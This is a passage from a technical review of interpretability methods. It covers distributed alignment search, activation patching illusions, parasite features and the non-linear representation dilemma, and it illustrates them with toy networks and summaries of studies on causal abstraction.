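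The toy network shows how both descriptions can fit the same numbers. Its hidden state (x, 0, x) can be split into three parts:

(x, 0, x) = (x/2, x/2, 0) + (x/2, −x/2, 0) + (0, 0, x)

These parts contribute x, −x and x to the output. On this view, the network copies its input twice and cancels one of the copies. Patching along (1,1,0) replaces the first x with 5 and leaves x at 1 in the other two parts, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. This explanation doesn't require a dormant component to become active, because the patch separates two contributions that normally cancel.

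Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and show that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes (1,1,0) look like the true direction and h3 no longer look special. They reject the cancelling account for GPT-2 because they think strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common, and because such directions appear even with random weights. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different jobs, so an explanation should not freely mix their activations. These are reasons to prefer one description, but the patching results do not establish which is correct.

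Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" and the same IOI results, and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. It omits most of the discussion of why the effect deserves the name, perhaps only because conference papers have to be short. Both versions recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which later parts of the model cannot bypass, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

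### Activations outside their normal range

Later work treats dormant directions as one case of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching often produces activations unlike those from any normal input. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0,0). Patching that takes the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disc. The paper also reports shifts away from the normal range with three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

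Grant and colleagues do not think all such shifts matter. A shift that makes no difference to later computation is harmless to many claims about that computation, which fits the reply's view of the nullspace. A shift is more worrying if it activates a pathway that normal inputs do not activate. In one of their small examples, adding the average difference between two classes changes the network's decision, but for some inputs it does so only through a unit that neither class normally activates. The patch controls the decision but does not show how the network normally makes it, so whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made.

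They also tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS for patched activations that differ from normal ones with the same variable values. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty made the patched activations more normal without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments that shifted activations less from normal transferred better to new classes. But a small shift can still activate a silent pathway, so the penalty only lowers the risk.

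The training objective can add to the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. By this approximation, since patching the MLP direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole layer has an effect of −8%, the layer's other directions contribute about −55%.

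DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit, so it tends to select such parts. In a movie-review task, a direction trained this way just before the output had 2 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. In the IOI experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximize the logit difference, and even their residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Its 140.7% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the signal the direction normally carries, though this does not make the direction false.

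A direction can mislead even when nothing dormant is involved. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. It also has an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. If we take the direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number, and patch along it from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the verb can change from "is" to "are". This wrongly suggests that gender controls verb number. Since the model normally uses the verb-number direction, looking for unusual activity along it might not reveal the mistake.

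This mistake would be easy to catch without patching, because an algorithm in which gender sets verb number predicts "the woman are", which the model does not write. Comparing outputs would miss a false algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs and is wrong only about the model's internal variables. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful feature must match the algorithm under intervention, but that a match is not enough to show that a feature is faithful.

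## If any mapping is allowed, does every network implement every algorithm?

More than one algorithm can match the same network under intervention, even if nobody rotates its activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ. Many algorithms build XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

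The researchers tried to match two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons in this network. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They then trained many more networks on simple logical functions, with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

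Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, which can happen because one layer copies a result from the previous layer. Explanations with different algorithms are a bigger problem, because they give different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so spare capacity may be one reason a network has several.

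IIA compares only final outputs, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria from the full theory of causal abstraction could help. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even if every variable must match, a network can still be mapped to any algorithm when the alignment map can be any invertible function.

### A map for every algorithm

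Their theorem covers any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. It guarantees an invertible map that makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
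- Every answer is reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations leads to it.
- The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mild. For example, they prove that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if one ignores rounding.

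The proof in effect hides a lookup table inside the map. The two-neuron network that illustrated distributed alignment search (DAS) is big enough to show how. It answers yes only if x1 and x2 are both 1, which it decides by checking whether h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Here are two algorithms for the task:

- **Copying:** V is a copy of x1, and the answer is yes if V and x2 are both 1.
- **Matching:** W is 1 if x1 equals x2, and the answer is yes if W and x1 are both 1.

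The network implements copying under some rotation, but it doesn't implement matching under any. If it implemented matching, swapping in W from the source (0,0) would make it answer yes on the base (1,0), because W is 1 on the source and x1 is 1 on the base. But h1 + h2 never exceeds about 1.35, whichever rotated coordinates the experimenter swaps, so the network still answers no.

An unrestricted map avoids this difficulty. If we number the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4 and give input n the new coordinates (n, n), either coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first one determines both V and W. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base, which gives pairs such as (1,3) that no input produces. The map has to send each of these pairs back to some activations, but nothing in the network determines which. Whoever builds the map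 can therefore look up the algorithm's prediction and choose activations that produce it.

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Copying predicts | Matching predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (1,1) | 4, 2 | yes | no |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 1, 3 | no | yes |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 1, 4 | no | yes |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 4, 1 | no | no |

The map could fit matching by sending (1,3) to h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, which add up to 3 and give a yes. It could instead fit copying by sending (1,3) to h1 = −1 and h2 = 0, which give a no. There are twelve such pairs and infinitely many activations for each answer, so the map can give every pair its own activation and stay invertible. Either algorithm can therefore get an IIA of 100% with the same network weights.

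The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The inputs are countable, so the possible swaps are too. Uncountably many activations lead to any given answer, so there is always an unused one available for the map.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier DAS experiments using both rotations and reversible neural networks as maps. Reversible networks can bend the space of activations in complicated ways. They measured IIA on examples they had not used to train the maps.

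On the hierarchical equality task, using rotations as the maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier layers for the algorithms that compare pairs of objects. This drop, which a researcher might take as evidence that the network no longer stores the comparisons there, disappeared when reversible networks replaced the rotations, with IIA close to 100% in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

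The results for indirect object identification (IOI) were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task during training, but reversible maps gave an IIA of 100% for all four when their weights were random.

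The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. The IIA with an eight-layer reversible map was nearly 100% at every stage of training, while the IIA with a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

The results for random weights go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the map, rather than the network, can do the computation. After a swap, the inverse map receives information about both inputs and can turn it into activations that lead to the right answer. But it cannot correct the answers the network gives without a swap. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the inverse map restores the original activations. Checking accuracy without swaps therefore identifies an untrained network, but not a false algorithm attributed to a network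 that solves the task.

Another of their experiments addresses that case. The input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the first or last pair matches, then answers yes if the middle pair matches too. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for the second algorithm.

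| Map for the second layer | IIA of the algorithm trained into the network | IIA of the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | about 100% | about 75% or 65%, depending on the network |
| Reversible network | about 100% | about 100% |

The researchers knew in advance which algorithm the network used, so this result is direct evidence that a flexible map can hide it. It is weaker evidence that rotations can be trusted in general, because training had put the variables in separate neurons, where a simple map was likely to find them.

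Flexible maps did not always succeed. In the hierarchical equality task, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that stores the first object. With a reversible network as the map, IIA exceeded 99% when the map was fitted to 1,000 training examples, but did not exceed 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small for such a complicated function. They also found no good map for one of five training runs of the largest Pythia model, even though the model from that run had learned the task.

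### How complex may the map be?

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, but if they allow every map, they can make any algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher IIA is worth. They lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because, in the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score rose as the model learned. However, they admit they cannot justify this intuition formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

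Researchers had already faced this problem with probing classifiers. A simple probe can miss information in the network, while a complex one can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. According to Sutter and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed controlling for a probe's ability to memorise, while other researchers measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity directly. These proposals did not settle the debate.

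Probes can succeed by learning the task themselves. Interventions were meant to avoid this problem by testing whether a network uses information, not only whether it contains it. This works if the experimenter fixes the location of the intervention in advance. But if the experimenter trains the map with gradient descent, an intervention can also succeed because the map has learned the task.

Restricting the search to linear maps reduces this risk but does not remove it, since even linear maps can find parasite features. *Parasite Features* says that more expressive maps make such mistakes more likely, but still recommends trying them when simple ones fail, because there is growing evidence that models do not encode everything linearly. Finding a parasite feature also does not prove that the real variable is absent, since the model might encode it non-linearly.

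### Can a network implement an algorithm that does not explain it?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and place it in an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also divide the system into parts with the right causal relations. The theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's because its maps meet causal requirements of this kind.

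Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition anyway. An experimenter can use even a bizarre map, at least in principle, to change one variable of the algorithm while leaving the others alone, and to predict what will happen next. They see no fault in this, on the view that causal explanation is about control and what would have happened otherwise. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure.

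If any mapping is allowed and the theorem's assumptions hold, saying that a network implements an algorithm tells us nothing beyond the fact that it solves the task. Geiger and colleagues therefore separate implementation from explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on new inputs or after further training, so a good explanation has to help them predict that behaviour.

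Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child uses the algorithm that compares each pair, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. A failure would suggest that the child's internal variable stands for sameness of faces rather than sameness in general. This kind of prediction works only if the system itself assigns new inputs to the right values of the variable. A lookup table built for a fixed set of inputs gives no reason to expect that.

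Geiger and colleagues also play down the theorem's practical importance, saying that Sutter's team could not learn the required maps even using reversible networks with many layers. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object and of one Pythia run. But the learned maps scored near-perfectly for the other algorithms on the equality task, for random Pythia models, and for the networks trained to use a rival algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore have to base their reply on prediction rather than on the difficulty of finding bad maps.

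### Does prediction rule out the bad maps?

The IOI experiments offer a partial test, in which new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

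The researchers tried only one algorithm and did not separate simple maps from complex ones. Nobody has shown that the false algorithms in the six-object task would fail a similar test. Both algorithms scored about 100% on new examples, but these came from the same distribution as the training examples. A more informative experiment would fit both algorithms with a flexible map and then test them on a different kind of input.

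Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that causal variables help with prediction. Huang's team used linear maps to find variables inside language models, then used them to predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, the task of judging whether a price lies between two limits can be given in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models were right when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used. The method worked on variants where other ways of predicting behaviour could fail.

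This is a good reason to look for such variables, since a false account of how a model works would be unlikely to predict its mistakes by luck. But an experiment that uses only linear maps cannot show that non-linear maps predict worse. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and task.

### Testing the tests on known explanations

Another way to judge a measure such as IIA is to test it on systems whose correct explanation is already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a gas of simulated particles that approximately obeys the ideal gas law, a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights come from a known program. For each system, they wrote a valid explanation and deliberately broken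 alternatives, then tested more than thirty measures on these explanations.

Measures that compare outputs, or that ask what information a system contains, did not reliably tell valid explanations from broken ones. Causal measures did better, but only one family passed every test. Its members are versions of the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which the researchers introduced. In the notation of the consistency condition, with N for the detailed system and A for its explanation, it is roughly:

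CAE = average over interventions i of D(state of A after ω(i), τ(state of N after i))

D measures how far apart two states are. Unlike IIA, the CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also includes interventions on unmapped variables, the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. The experimenter replaces their values with noise, and any effect on the result counts as an error.

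In six experiments with planted faults, IIA detected two of the faults. The CAE detected four without the test of unmapped variables and all six with it. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare faults require more. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, a researcher needs roughly 3/p random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, or about 300 for a fault that affects 1% of inputs.

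The test of unmapped variables can be too strict. In the hand-built equality network, the neurons k1 to k4 don't belong to any variable of the algorithm, but they carry its results to the output. Filling them with noise would change the answer and count against a correct explanation, unless the researcher assigned them to a variable first. Noise can also push a system into states it never normally enters. In one of the six experiments, this raised the error of the valid explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

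The benchmark also doesn't test the search for a map, which is the step the theorem relies on. Méloux and colleagues built every map by hand, whereas DAS searches for one that makes the algorithm fit. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still give a low CAE. Testing unmapped variables, intervening on several variables at once and requiring separate groups of variables all make this harder, but none of them limits how complex a learned map can be.
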